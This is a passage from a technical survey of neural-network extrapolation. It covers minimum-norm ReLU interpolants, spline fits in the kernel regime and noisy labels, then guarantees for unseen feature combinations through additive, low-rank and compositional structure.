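Hanin also derives an accuracy guarantee from the fact that no minimizer is steeper than the steepest segment between neighbouring data points. If the true function never changes faster than L per unit of x, and the m training points are evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, then every minimizer is within 2L/m of the truth on that interval. The proof compares each input with its nearest training point. The same comparison shows that the error at a distance d beyond the last point is at most 2Ld, provided that the limit L still holds there.

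### Four points from a parabola

The points (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on y = x². The three segments joining them have slopes −1, 1 and 3, so the data curve upward at x = 0 and x = 1, and the minimum cost is 4.

To the right of the data, every minimizer follows the line through (1, 1) and (2, 4), which is 3x − 2, and to the left it follows −x. These lines give 28 at x = 10 and 10 at x = −10, while the parabola equals 100 at both points. More data from the same range would hardly help. With points spaced h apart up to x = 2, the last segment has slope 4 − h, so the prediction at x = 10 is 36 − 8h, which is always below 36.

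Minimizing the weights does not determine a unique function between x = 0 and x = 1. The slope has to rise from −1 to 3 and average 1 over the interval. One minimizer joins the two data points with a straight line and gives 0.5 at x = 0.5. Another extends both outer lines until they meet at x = 0.5, where its value is −0.5. Any convex piecewise-linear curve that passes through the two data points and stays between these two functions is also a minimizer. The true value at x = 0.5, 0.25, is possible, but minimizing the weights does not favor it over the other possible values.

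A penalty on the biases settles the matter. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, add bⱼ² to each unit's share of the penalty. The cheapest version of a unit then costs |a|√(w² + b²), which is its slope change times √(1 + c²), where c = −b/w is the position of its bend. The cost of a function becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

Bends far from the origin now cost more than bends near it, and exactly one function minimizes the cost.

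In the example, the slope must still rise by 4, and the average position of the bends must be 0.5 for the function to pass through (1, 1). The weight √(1 + x²) curves upward, so spreading the bends out around 0.5 increases the penalty. Joining the dots gives a penalty of 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. A single bend at 0.5 gives 4√1.25, or about 4.47, and is the unique minimizer. Its value at x = 0.5 is −0.5, which is further from the parabola than the 0.5 from joining the dots. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether such sparse solutions help generalization. The outer lines are unchanged, so the predictions at 10 and −10 are still 28 and 10.

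Boursier and Flammarion prove that the unique minimizer has the fewest bends of any function that fits the data, provided the data never keep curving the same way through six or more consecutive points. A stretch with three points in a straight line doesn't count. Data from a piecewise-linear function satisfy this condition, but six points from a parabola do not, and the paper gives an example of six such points where the minimizer has more bends than necessary.

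The preference for few bends also depends on where the inputs lie. If we shift the four inputs by 100, the weighting factor √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line near the data. The single bend's advantage in the penalty then falls from 0.36 to about 0.0000005, which could hardly affect training.

Penalizing the biases along with the weights reduced the number of bends in some trained networks. With 200 hidden units and a penalty factor of 0.001, Boursier and Flammarion obtained a function with two bends, the fewest that can fit their data, when the penalty covered the biases. When it covered only the weights, the bends were scattered and part of the curve looked almost smooth. When training started from small weights, both penalties gave few bends.

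### Why the kernel regime gives smooth curves

In the kernel regime, the network fits the same four points with a smooth curve. Williams, Trager and colleagues explain why in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019), for the case where only the output weights change. Each unit's bend then stays where it started, and training finds the output weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the function needs a slope change of 4 in some region, and all the input weights are 1. A single unit with output weight 4 contributes 16 to the sum of squares. Four units with weight 1 contribute 4, and a hundred units with weight 0.04 contribute 0.16. Spreading the change over many bends therefore makes the sum much smaller. When the input weights can change as well, the smallest sum of squares over both sets of weights is the same in all three cases.

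As the width grows, the quantity that training minimizes becomes

∫ f″(x)²/ν(x) dx,

where ν(x) depends on how densely the initial weights place bends near x. If the biases start out uniformly distributed over an interval, independently of the input weights, ν is constant across the data and the solution is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at the training points. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) arrives at a cubic spline too.

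The initial weights determine which regime applies. Williams and colleagues show that, for each unit, the squared output weight minus the squares of the input weight and the bias stays constant during training. If this number is very negative, the bends barely move and the fit is smooth. If it is large and positive, the bends move towards the training points and gather there, so the fit is straight between those points.

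Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove a version for finite networks. After one subtracts a suitable straight line from the training outputs, gradient descent on a network with n hidden units ends within roughly 1/√n of the curve that minimizes a weighted integral of the squared second derivative. If the initial function is not zero, the integral applies to the difference between the trained and initial functions. With normally distributed initial weights, the curvature penalty grows like (1 + x²)², so the curve bends less at points far from the origin. Stopping the training early gives approximately a smoothing spline, which has less curvature but fits the training points less closely.

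Their theorem for one input covers only the range of the data. For several inputs, they have a result that also holds outside it, for suitable initial weights. The learned function is then

Σⱼ λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + a linear function,

where the coefficients satisfy Σⱼ λⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ = 0. Each term grows like the cube of the distance, but these two conditions cancel the cubic and quadratic parts far from the data. What remains is a straight line along each ray. With one input, the formula gives the natural cubic spline, which is exactly straight beyond the outermost points.

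The table compares these answers for the four points. Its last column uses the same neural tangent kernel with biases as the earlier examples. This kernel comes from training both layers, starting from normally distributed weights.

| x | x² | Smallest weights, free biases | Smallest weights, penalized biases | Natural cubic spline | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
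| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 28 | 31.2 | 20.5 |

Between the data points, the smooth fits are much closer to the parabola than the fit with a single bend. At 10, which is beyond the data, every method is wrong by at least 68, while the choice of method changes the prediction by at most 11.

### Noisy labels

The theorems above apply to any training outputs, including ones with random errors. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) study the network that fits such outputs exactly with the smallest weights, biases included. Their training inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and each output is the true function's value plus independent noise.

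Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would be fairly harmless, because each prediction would lie between two neighbouring outputs and its error would be about as large as the noise. But the minimum-norm function sometimes avoids a bend by continuing two lines until they meet, as in the parabola example, which can produce a spike. For example, suppose the points are (0, −1), (0.01, 1), (0.11, 1) and (0.12, −1). The outer segments have slopes of 200 and −200. The network continues both and reaches 11 at x = 0.06, although no training output exceeds 1. A spike's height is roughly the length of the middle gap divided by the longer of its two neighbouring gaps. If the points are evenly spaced, a spike is at most about twice as high as the outputs around it.

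The effect of the spikes depends on how we measure error. With many random points, the chance that both neighbouring gaps are shorter than a small fraction δ of the typical gap is about δ², and the spike is then about 1/δ high. The average p-th power of the height therefore involves the integral of δ^(1−p) near zero, which is finite for p below 2 and infinite from 2 upward. Joshi and colleagues prove that for p between 1 and 2, the average of |error|^p stays within a constant multiple of its value for the true function as the number of examples grows, with a constant proportional to 1/(2 − p). They call this tempered overfitting. They also prove that the average squared error grows without bound, at least when the noise is normally distributed. This growth should be slow, because the integral for p = 2 diverges only logarithmically. On an evenly spaced grid, the error is tempered for every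 p.

Even for the absolute error, overfitting is tempered only with high probability. The expected error over random training sets is infinite because of extrapolation. Between the last training point and the end of the interval, the network follows the line through the last two training points, which can be arbitrarily steep because the points can be arbitrarily close together. The error there is usually small because the stretch is usually very short.

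Predictions well outside the interval are much less accurate, because they depend only on the two outermost points on that side. With n points, these two are typically about 1/n apart, and noise with standard deviation σ makes their outputs differ by about 1.4σ, so the slope error is about 1.4σn. With σ = 0.1, the prediction one unit past the data is off by about 140 for 1,000 points and about 1,400 for 10,000. Collecting more noisy data from the same interval therefore makes the extrapolation worse, even if the points are evenly spaced.

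This happens because the network fits the noise exactly. Joshi and colleagues note that if training instead balances the error on the data against the size of the weights, the network's error inside the interval converges to the lowest possible error under mild assumptions.

### More than one input

With several inputs, a unit bends the function along a line, plane or hyperplane, so the total change of slope needs a new definition. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) provides one. For a function of d inputs, one applies the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate) raised to the power (d + 1)/2, integrates the result over every hyperplane (the Radon transform), and adds up the absolute values of these integrals. Parhi and Nowak, among others, have further developed the link between weight norm and slope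 change for any number of inputs.

A formula for the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function does not describe the minimizers as simply as Hanin's theorem does. Boursier and Flammarion expect that characterizing the minimizers will be very challenging for networks with several inputs. The rule about the two outermost points has no obvious counterpart there, since a set of points in the plane has no second-outermost point.

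Suppose a network has two inputs and no free linear term, and the second input had the same value in every training example. On the training data, a unit's weight on the second input then only adds a constant to its bias. Setting that weight to zero and adjusting the bias leaves the fit unchanged and makes the weights smaller. So no minimizer's prediction depends on the second input, even at values not seen in training. Whether that prediction is right depends on the true function, as with the prediction of 0 at x = −3 in the first example.

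Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, calculate how fast minimum-norm interpolants approach the true function inside the unit ball as the data become denser. Let h be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. For ReLU units, if the outputs are free of noise and the true function has a finite norm, the root-mean-square error is at most a constant times h^(3/4) times that norm. They prove that no higher power of h is possible in the worst case if the training inputs stay some distance from the boundary.

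The power 3/4 doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the amount of data needed for a given h does. Halving the error bound requires an h about 2.5 times smaller, which takes about 2.5 times as many points with one input and about 10,000 times as many with ten.

Their penalty also differs from the plain sum of squared weights. Units that are active only in a small cap near the edge of the ball add little to it, whereas the bias penalty of Boursier and Flammarion heavily penalizes bends far from the origin. The theorem measures error only inside the ball, and units that are off throughout the ball add nothing to the penalty.

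### Does training find these functions?

These results describe networks with the smallest weights, which training may not produce. Hanin considers it plausible "but by no means obvious" that gradient descent with a vanishing weight penalty reaches such a network, and leaves the question open.

*On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that if we take the best network for each size of the penalty and let the penalty shrink to zero, those networks can only approach ones with the smallest weights. The proof doesn't cover training, and gradient descent may not find the best network for any given penalty.

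Small experiments with one input suggest that training can reach the minimum cost. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units, using a penalty factor of 0.00001. Both networks reached the minimum cost, 4.35, but they computed visibly different functions, as expected when the minimizer isn't unique.

Reaching the minimum can take a long time, though. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network with 100 units that learned a sum of three ReLU functions with a penalty factor of 0.001. By time 1, the network had nearly fitted the data, but its weights were large and it predicted poorly on new inputs. The weights began to shrink only around time 1,000, which is one divided by the penalty factor. By about time 100,000, they were much smaller and the network predicted much better. The minimizer becomes the minimum-norm interpolant only as the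 penalty goes to zero, and the time before the weights begin to shrink then grows without bound. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) divides the training of such a network into three stages, for the case where the initial weights are large and all weights decay.

Starting from small weights can keep training from reaching the network with the lowest penalized loss. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) proves that on certain data sets, all the active units line up in a single direction early in training, so the network behaves like a single unit. A network that uses two directions would achieve a lower penalized loss, but training with weight decay doesn't reach it, however small the penalty factor is. For networks with the activation z², *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) guarantees that training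 with a shrinking penalty selects the minimum-norm interpolant, but only when the network is wide enough for training to reach the global minimum.

Without weight decay, the evidence is more mixed. In the kernel regime, training gives the smooth curves described above. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that, if the training inputs are at right angles to one another, gradient descent in continuous time approaches a minimum-norm interpolant as the initial weights shrink to zero. This interpolant has two units, one for the positive outputs and one for the negative ones. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) recounts a 2025 proof that training usually fails to reach the minimum norm unless the number of units is roughly exponential in the number of examples. It adds that, with high probability, the trained network's norm is still within a constant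 factor of the minimum.

Boursier and Flammarion also point to a 2023 proof by Chistikov, Englert and Lazić that training can favour the function with the fewest bends over the one with the smallest weights. These are often the same function, which may be why earlier researchers expected training to find minimum-norm solutions in general. The theory is more settled for classifiers. Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that very wide two-layer networks trained with the logistic loss approach the smallest-norm function that separates the classes by a fixed margin.

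A norm within a constant factor of the smallest does not determine what a network does beyond its data. In the parabola example, the smallest norm is 4. A network that fits the four points with a norm of up to 8 can have one more bend at x = 2, which changes the slope from 3 to anything between −1 and 7. Its prediction at x = 10 can then be anything from −4 to 60.

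## When can a model be proved right on unseen combinations of familiar features?

An input like the camel in a meadow combines familiar features in a way that never occurred in training. For such inputs, we need to know whether a model's answers on the training combinations determine its answer on the new one. Results about final slopes and limiting values don't help with this.

Dong and Ma (2022) ask in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* whether two functions from a given class that agree on the training distribution P must also agree on the test distribution Q. If so, and if the true function belongs to the class, then any model from the class that is accurate on P is also accurate on Q, however it was trained.

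For two-layer ReLU networks the answer is no. Suppose all inputs have length 1, and t is a test input at a distance of at least ε from the training support. The single hidden unit

a·max(0, t·x − 1 + ε²/2)

is zero at every training input, because t·x exceeds 1 − ε²/2 only within distance ε of t. At t itself the unit outputs aε²/2, and a can be any number. Adding this unit to a network therefore leaves all the training outputs unchanged and shifts the output at t by as much as we like. Training may still favour one of these networks over the others, but that takes a separate argument.

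### Additive models

A guarantee needs a smaller class of functions. Dong and Ma choose additive models,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂),

where f₁ and f₂ can be any functions at all. Suppose a model scores a photograph by adding a number for the animal to a number for the landscape. If the training set contains only camels in deserts and cows in meadows, we can add 5 to the camel's number and subtract 5 from the desert's. No training score changes, but the score for a camel in a meadow rises by 5. Now add some photographs of camels in zoos and cows in zoos. The additive form then forces

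score(camel, meadow) = score(camel, zoo) + score(cow, meadow) − score(cow, zoo),

and the training data contain all three terms on the right.

Dong and Ma prove a general version (Theorem 3.1) for features with finitely many values. Let R be the largest ratio Q(xᵢ = t)/P(xᵢ = t) over both features and all their values. It measures how far each feature's own distribution shifts, and it equals 1 if neither shifts. For any two additive functions f and g,

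E_Q[(f − g)²] ≤ (2R/λ₂) · E_P[(f − g)²].

λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the probabilities of the training combinations. It equals 1 − r, where r is the largest correlation between any function of x₁ and any function of x₂ in the training distribution.

The proof uses the difference h = f − g, which is also additive, so h = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂). Adding a constant to h₁ and subtracting it from h₂ doesn't change h, so we can choose h₁ and h₂ to have the same mean under P. Let S_P be the average of h₁² + h₂² under P, and S_Q the same average under Q.

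- Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², E_Q[h²] is at most 2S_Q.
- S_Q depends only on each feature's own distribution, so it is at most R·S_P.
- Under P, h₁ and h₂ can partly cancel each other, which hides an error from the training data. Because their correlation is never below −r, at least a fraction 1 − r of S_P survives, so S_P is at most E_P[h²]/λ₂.

Multiplying the three factors gives the theorem. (The published proof fixes the free constant by making the plain sums of the values of h₁ and h₂ equal. Its last step then holds in general only if all the marginal probabilities are equal. Using the means repairs it.)

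The theorem gives a finite bound when R is finite and λ₂ is positive. R is finite if every value of each feature that occurs in testing also occurs in training. λ₂ depends on a graph with a dot for every animal and every landscape, and a line between two dots if they occur together in training. It is positive exactly when the graph is in one piece. With only camels in deserts and cows in meadows, the graph has two pieces, and the zoo joins them.

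Connected training data is enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee may not be tight. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the squared error on camels in meadows can be up to 12 times the average squared error in training, and the theorem's bound is 27 times. The error can be larger with longer chains. For example, training might cover only a staircase of 19 cells along the diagonal of a table with ten rows and ten columns. The value in the far corner then comes from adding and subtracting all 19 observed values, so errors of 0.1 in each can add up to 1.9.

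### What correlation costs

The simplest case has two features that each equal 1 or −1 equally often, with correlation ρ. Suppose the model's error is δ(x₁ − x₂). This is zero whenever the features agree and ±2δ when they differ. They differ in a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the training examples, so the mean squared error in training is 2δ²(1 − ρ). If x₁ = −x₂ in every test input, the mean squared error there is 4δ². It has grown by a factor of

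2/(1 − ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Training examples with x₁ ≠ x₂ | Growth of mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 100 |

The theorem gives the same factor because R = 1 and λ₂ = 1 − ρ, so its bound is exact here. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 in training can become 0.5 when ρ = 0.98.

The additive assumption doesn't help in this example, though. All four combinations occur in training whenever ρ is below 1, and a model of any form could have all its error in the 1% of examples where the features differ. Additivity matters when some combinations never occur in training, as with the camel in the meadow.

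Dong and Ma also treat features with continuous values. In Theorem 3.2 there are d features, each with the same distribution in training and testing, and every pair of features is jointly normal. The mean squared difference between two additive functions then grows by at most d/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With two features, λ_min = 1 − |ρ|, so the bound is again 2/(1 − |ρ|). (Checking pairs of features is not enough with three or more. If x₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with x₁ and x₂ independent and of unit variance, no correlation exceeds 0.71, but λ_min is 0 and an error proportional to x₁ + x₂ − √2·x₃ is invisible in training.)

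A correlation matrix can control the errors of arbitrary functions, even though it describes only linear relationships, because of a special property of the normal distribution. An arbitrary function of a normal variable can be written as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. For two jointly normal features with correlation ρ, the n-th polynomials of x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρⁿ, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Since ρⁿ shrinks as n grows, nonlinear errors are easier to detect than linear ones. At ρ = 0.98, an error proportional to x₁² − x₂² can grow by a factor of at most about 50 on unseen combinations, compared with 100 for x₁ − x₂.

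Theorem 3.3 replaces single features with two groups of features and allows the model to contain any interaction within a group. The factor is at most 2/λ_min if the inputs are normal with mean zero in both training and testing, each group has the same distribution in both, and the features within a group are uncorrelated with unit variance. The proof doesn't extend to three groups.

When two features are jointly normal and not perfectly correlated, every pair of values can occur in training, so the test inputs are inside the training support. The theorem is still informative, because some inputs can be vastly more common in testing than in training. With three features, Theorem 3.2 can cover inputs that never occur in training. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal variables, and let x₃ have the absolute value of a third independent normal variable and the sign of x₁x₂. Every pair of features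 is then independent, but x₁x₂x₃ is never negative, so half of the eight sign patterns are missing from training. On test data that contain only the missing patterns, an additive model has the same mean squared error as in training, because that error depends only on the distributions of pairs.

These are bounds on averages over Q. *Engression* (2023), which develops another method for extrapolation, notes that Dong and Ma did not study a model's behaviour at individual points outside the support. The theorem for finitely many values can be applied to a single combination if Q consists of that combination alone. The theorems for normal features can't be used this way because Q must keep each feature's own distribution, so a model could satisfy their bound and still be badly wrong on a rare input.

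Both the true function and the model have to be additive. Dong and Ma trained two kinds of network on data from a random additive function of two feature groups. One was a sum of two small networks, one for each group. The other was a single network that received all the features and could represent everything the first could. Both had losses of about 0.001 on the training distribution. When the correlations in the data changed, the additive model's loss was 0.00118 and the single network's was 0.01235, about ten times as high.

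### When the features themselves are unknown

Dong and Ma assume that the input is already divided into features. But a photograph is a list of pixel values, with no separate entries for the animal and the landscape.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a guarantee that includes finding the features. They assume that unobserved quantities z, such as the positions of objects, generate each image, and that the image is a sum of one picture per object:

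x = Σ_B f_B(z_B),

where z_B is the block of quantities belonging to object B. The learner sees only images. It trains an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and an additive decoder, which turns the numbers back into the image. If reconstruction is perfect on the training distribution, then under certain conditions each learned block corresponds to one true object, up to relabelling and a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The learned decoder then also produces correct images for every combination of block values that occurred separately in training.

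The conditions are stricter than those for additive models with known features. The true images must depend on the hidden quantities smoothly and invertibly. The training support must be in one piece, and each object's picture must determine its block. The pictures must also be sufficiently nonlinear, meaning that the first and second derivatives of all the objects' pictures are together linearly independent. If the pictures are linear, so that x = Az for some matrix A, the features can't be identified, because replacing z by any invertible linear mixture of its entries and adjusting A gives the same images with a decoder that is still additive. Dong and Ma don't need the nonlinearity condition because their features are given.

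In one experiment, the training images showed two balls at varying heights, but never both in the upper half. Each decoder was scored on how well its learned numbers tracked the true heights, with 100 as the maximum. Over ten runs, the additive decoder averaged 91.5 on the training distribution and 89.5 on images with both balls high, while an ordinary decoder averaged 70.6 and 73.7. Only the additive decoder could generate images with both balls high. The ordinary decoder had mixed up the two balls, but its very small reconstruction errors on the training images gave little sign of this.

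The corollary covers the decoder, which generates images. It doesn't guarantee that the trained encoder infers the correct block values from an unfamiliar image, though one could instead search for the values whose decoded image matches it. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that additive decoders can't model one object hiding another, that some recombinations may not be reasonable images, and that their theory requires the division into blocks to be specified in advance. The decoders practitioners use for scenes with several objects usually assign pixels to objects by comparing scores across objects, which makes them non-additive.

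Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, drop the additive form. They split the hidden quantities into c, which stays within its training range and determines the label, and s, which leaves its training range and has no effect on the label. In their example, c is the cow and s is the background. The task is to recover c for a new image, because a classifier that works from c is then right about the label. They give two alternative sets of conditions:

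- If s can change every pixel, as a camera angle does, c must take finitely many values, the images belonging to different values must be well separated, and s must stay close to its training range.
- If s changes only a sufficiently limited set of pixels, as a background may, it can move any distance. A cow on the moon is still recognizably a cow.

This guarantee covers the camel in the meadow if the landscape affects few enough pixels and the label is the animal. If the correct answer also depends on the landscape, the guarantee fails, and Kong and colleagues say extrapolation is then impossible in their setting. The method uses the new image to recover c, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that simply applies its trained weights. A year later, Aguilar and colleagues still described mathematically guaranteed extrapolation in deep learning as an unsolved problem.

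### Products and low-rank tables

Structures other than additivity can also determine missing combinations. Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 at the bottom left. If the table is additive, the missing entry is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, the missing entry is 3 × 2/1 = 6. Both rules fit the three known entries. When the output is a known invertible function of a sum, applying the inverse to the output gives an additive problem. For example, the logarithm turns products of positive numbers into sums.

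A table in which each entry is a sum of r such products has rank at most r. Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, connect unseen combinations with matrix completion, the problem of filling in missing entries of a low-rank table. Statisticians usually assume that the missing entries are scattered at random. Here a whole block is missing. Arrange the rows and columns so that the unseen block D is at the bottom right, with A at the top left, B at the top right and C at the bottom left. If A has the same rank as the whole table, then

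D = C·A⁺·B,

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which for a single non-zero number is 1 divided by it. The rank condition matters. If A is a single entry equal to 0.01, an error of 0.001 in it changes the prediction by about 10%, and if it is 0 the formula fails. Additive tables have rank at most 2, so the low-rank assumption allows more functions, but it also requires more combinations in training. A 2 × 2 table with one missing entry is enough for an additive model. A rank-2 model needs at least a 2 × 2 block for A alone. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more general patterns of coverage.

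Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use the same structure to reach inputs beyond the range of the data. Their method, bilinear transduction, writes a new input as a training input x′ (the anchor) plus a difference Δ, and models the output as a sum of products,

f(x′ + Δ) = φ(Δ)·ψ(x′),

where φ and ψ are learned functions that return lists of numbers. An input outside the training range then becomes an unseen combination of an anchor and a difference that each occurred in training.

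For x², the table of values f(x′ + Δ) has rank 3, because (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ². Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1. Anchors up to 0.5 are then enough to find the relation

f(x′ + 0.5) = 36·f(x′) − 80·f(x′ + 0.05) + 45·f(x′ + 0.1).

Applying it to the anchor 0.9 gives f(1.4) = 36 × 0.81 − 80 × 0.9025 + 45 × 1 = 1.96, which is correct. Because the coefficients are large, errors of 0.01 in the three values could change the answer by as much as 1.61. Choosing differences further apart would make the coefficients smaller, but the anchor and the differences must stay within the data.

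The sine has rank 2, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′·cos Δ + cos x′·sin Δ. This structure could therefore continue a sine wave that an ordinary ReLU network would continue in a straight line. The approach still depends on the rule staying the same outside the training data. A function that equals x² up to 1 and then continues in a straight line produces the same training data as x², but its full table doesn't have rank 3.

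Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, start from a more general form,

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

in which the rule C for combining the components is known and the components φ are learned. Addition is one choice of C. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), which applies bilinear transduction to learning control policies from recorded data, treats that method as the case where C is an inner product. How much the training data must cover depends on C. If C multiplies two components and the second is always 0 when z₁ = 7, the output is 0 in all those examples and φ₁(7) stays unknown, even though the value 7 is common. An additive rule wouldn't have this problem.

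### When features interact

All of these guarantees depend on the assumed structure holding for the missing combinations as well as the observed ones. Suppose the true function is x₁x₂, with features equal to 1 or −1, and training covers every combination except (1, 1). The function equals 1 at (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two training points. An additive model can match all three outputs exactly, but it must then predict −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 at (1, 1), where the correct answer is 1.

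The error can also be large when every combination appears in training. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁x₂ and ρ = 0.98. In training, x₁x₂ equals 1 in 99% of examples, so the best additive model replaces the interaction term with the constant 0.49. Its mean squared error in training is only about 0.01. When x₁ = −x₂, the interaction term equals −0.5, so the model is off by 0.99 on every such input.

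Dong and Ma's Proposition 2.1 allows for a truth that is only roughly additive. Write τ for the growth factor in their theorems, and ε for the mean squared error of the best additive function on an equal mixture of training and test inputs. The test error is then at most

(8τ + 4)·ε + 4τ·(training error).

When τ = 100, an ε of 0.001 alone adds 0.8 to the bound. ε can't be measured from training data, because it also covers the test inputs.

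Training data can provide a partial check. If two animals both appear in the same two landscapes, an additive score must satisfy

f(camel, desert) + f(cow, zoo) = f(camel, zoo) + f(cow, desert).

An additive model of a table with r₁ rows and r₂ columns has r₁ + r₂ − 1 free parameters. If the N observed combinations form one connected piece, they allow N − (r₁ + r₂ − 1) independent checks of the model. With ten rows and ten columns, 19 suitably placed combinations are enough to predict the other 81, but they leave nothing to check. Fifty connected combinations allow 31 checks. The four kinds of photograph in the zoo example allow no checks, because an additive model can match any four scores.

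Measuring the error separately on rare combinations also helps. In the example with ρ = 0.98, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten cases in which the features differ. The additive model's predictions for all of them would be off by about 1 in the same direction, but this would barely affect the overall error.

Correcting only some of the structure can make results worse, as happened when Aguilar and colleagues applied periodic features to only some of the interacting variables. Lachapelle and colleagues, who study additive decoders, leave open whether a learner could infer from data how to group the variables into the right blocks. They note that finer blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer functions.

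Checking a model on the observed combinations cannot rule out an interaction that appears only in the missing ones. In the example with three normal features, suppose the true function is an additive function plus 10 whenever x₁x₂x₃ is negative. The additive model fits the training distribution perfectly but is wrong by 10 on every input with a missing sign pattern. Finding the error would require labelled examples of those patterns.

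## What does training choose when the unseen combination is left open?

The guarantees for unseen combinations assume a structure such as additivity. Without that assumption, several rules can fit the same training data, and the network's prediction depends on how it represents its inputs and how it is trained.

### Three rules that fit the same labels

Suppose each input is a pair of binary features, and the training labels are 0 for (0,0) and 1 for both (0,1) and (1,0). Addition, OR (1 if at least one feature is 1) and XOR (1 if exactly one feature is 1) all fit these labels. For the missing pair (1,1), they give 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

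Let the kernel be 1 for identical pairs, a for pairs that share one feature and 0 for pairs that share none. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the weights on the examples (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), kernel regression has to satisfy

c₀ + a(c₁ + c₂) = 0, ac₀ + c₁ = 1, ac₀ + c₂ = 1.

This gives c₁ = c₂ = 1/(1 − 2a²). The pair (1,1) shares nothing with (0,0) and one feature with each of the other examples, so the prediction is

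a(c₁ + c₂) = 2a/(1 − 2a²).

The prediction is 2 at a = 0.5, the largest value that a valid kernel allows. It is 1 at a ≈ 0.366 and falls to 0 as a goes to 0. So the same regression on the same labels can agree with any of the three rules, depending on the similarities.

However, the prediction agrees with XOR only because the label XOR requires at (1,1) happens to be written as 0. At a = 0 the new pair resembles nothing in the training data, so the prediction is 0 whatever the labels are. If we write −1 for the label 0, XOR requires −1 at (1,1), but the prediction is 2a(1 + a)/(1 − 2a²), which is never negative.

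If the features are u₁ and u₂, each −1 or 1, every function of the pair is a sum of a constant, multiples of u₁ and u₂, and a multiple of the product u₁u₂. Among the functions that fit the training data, kernel regression returns the one with the smallest penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squared coefficients, with weight 1/(1 + 2a) on the constant, 1 on u₁ and u₂, and 1/(1 − 2a) on the product. As a approaches 0.5, the weight on the product grows without limit, so kernel regression approaches the additive fit, which is the only one without a product term.

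A network's depth affects these similarities. Suppose the input has one unit for each value of each feature, the hidden layers are random, infinitely wide ReLU layers without biases, and training changes only the output weights. The prediction for (1,1) is 2 with no hidden layer, 1.44 with one, 1.24 with two and 1.13 with three. As in the very deep networks discussed earlier, adding layers moves the prediction towards the average training output, here 2/3.

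### What a kernel can combine

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) develop the general theory for inputs made of several components, such as a shape and a colour, where the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that the model's output for any input is a sum of values, one for each of the input's components and one for each combination of those components that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

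The proof splits each kernel value into the similarity that two inputs gain from sharing one component, the extra similarity they gain from sharing a particular pair, and so on. If a combination never occurred in training, no example contributes to its term, so that term is zero. For an unseen pair, only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) remains. In the example with a ≈ 0.366, each of these two terms is 0.5.

These kernel models therefore can't do some tasks. Suppose items belong to hidden groups, and the task is to decide whether two items are in the same group. Someone who knows that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the models can't, because no sum of one value per item expresses sameness. With two groups, the task is XOR. The models can rank items, however, because the difference between two items' ranks is a sum of one value per item.

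Even when a sum could solve the task, the regression may learn the wrong one. Lippl and Stachenfeld define salience as a measure of how strongly a representation encodes each component and each combination. In the two-feature example, each feature has salience a and the pair has salience 1 − 2a. Unless the pair's salience is zero, the regression attributes part of every training output to the specific pair, and that part is missing from its prediction for a new pair. They call this a memorization leak.

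Their example is the addition of hidden values between −4 and 4, with training on every pair that includes a 0. If each component has salience 0.4, the prediction for a new pair is two thirds of the correct sum, so 3 + 4 gives 4.67. In general, if training combines p of the values with every other value, and both sets of values average zero, predictions shrink by the factor

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S),

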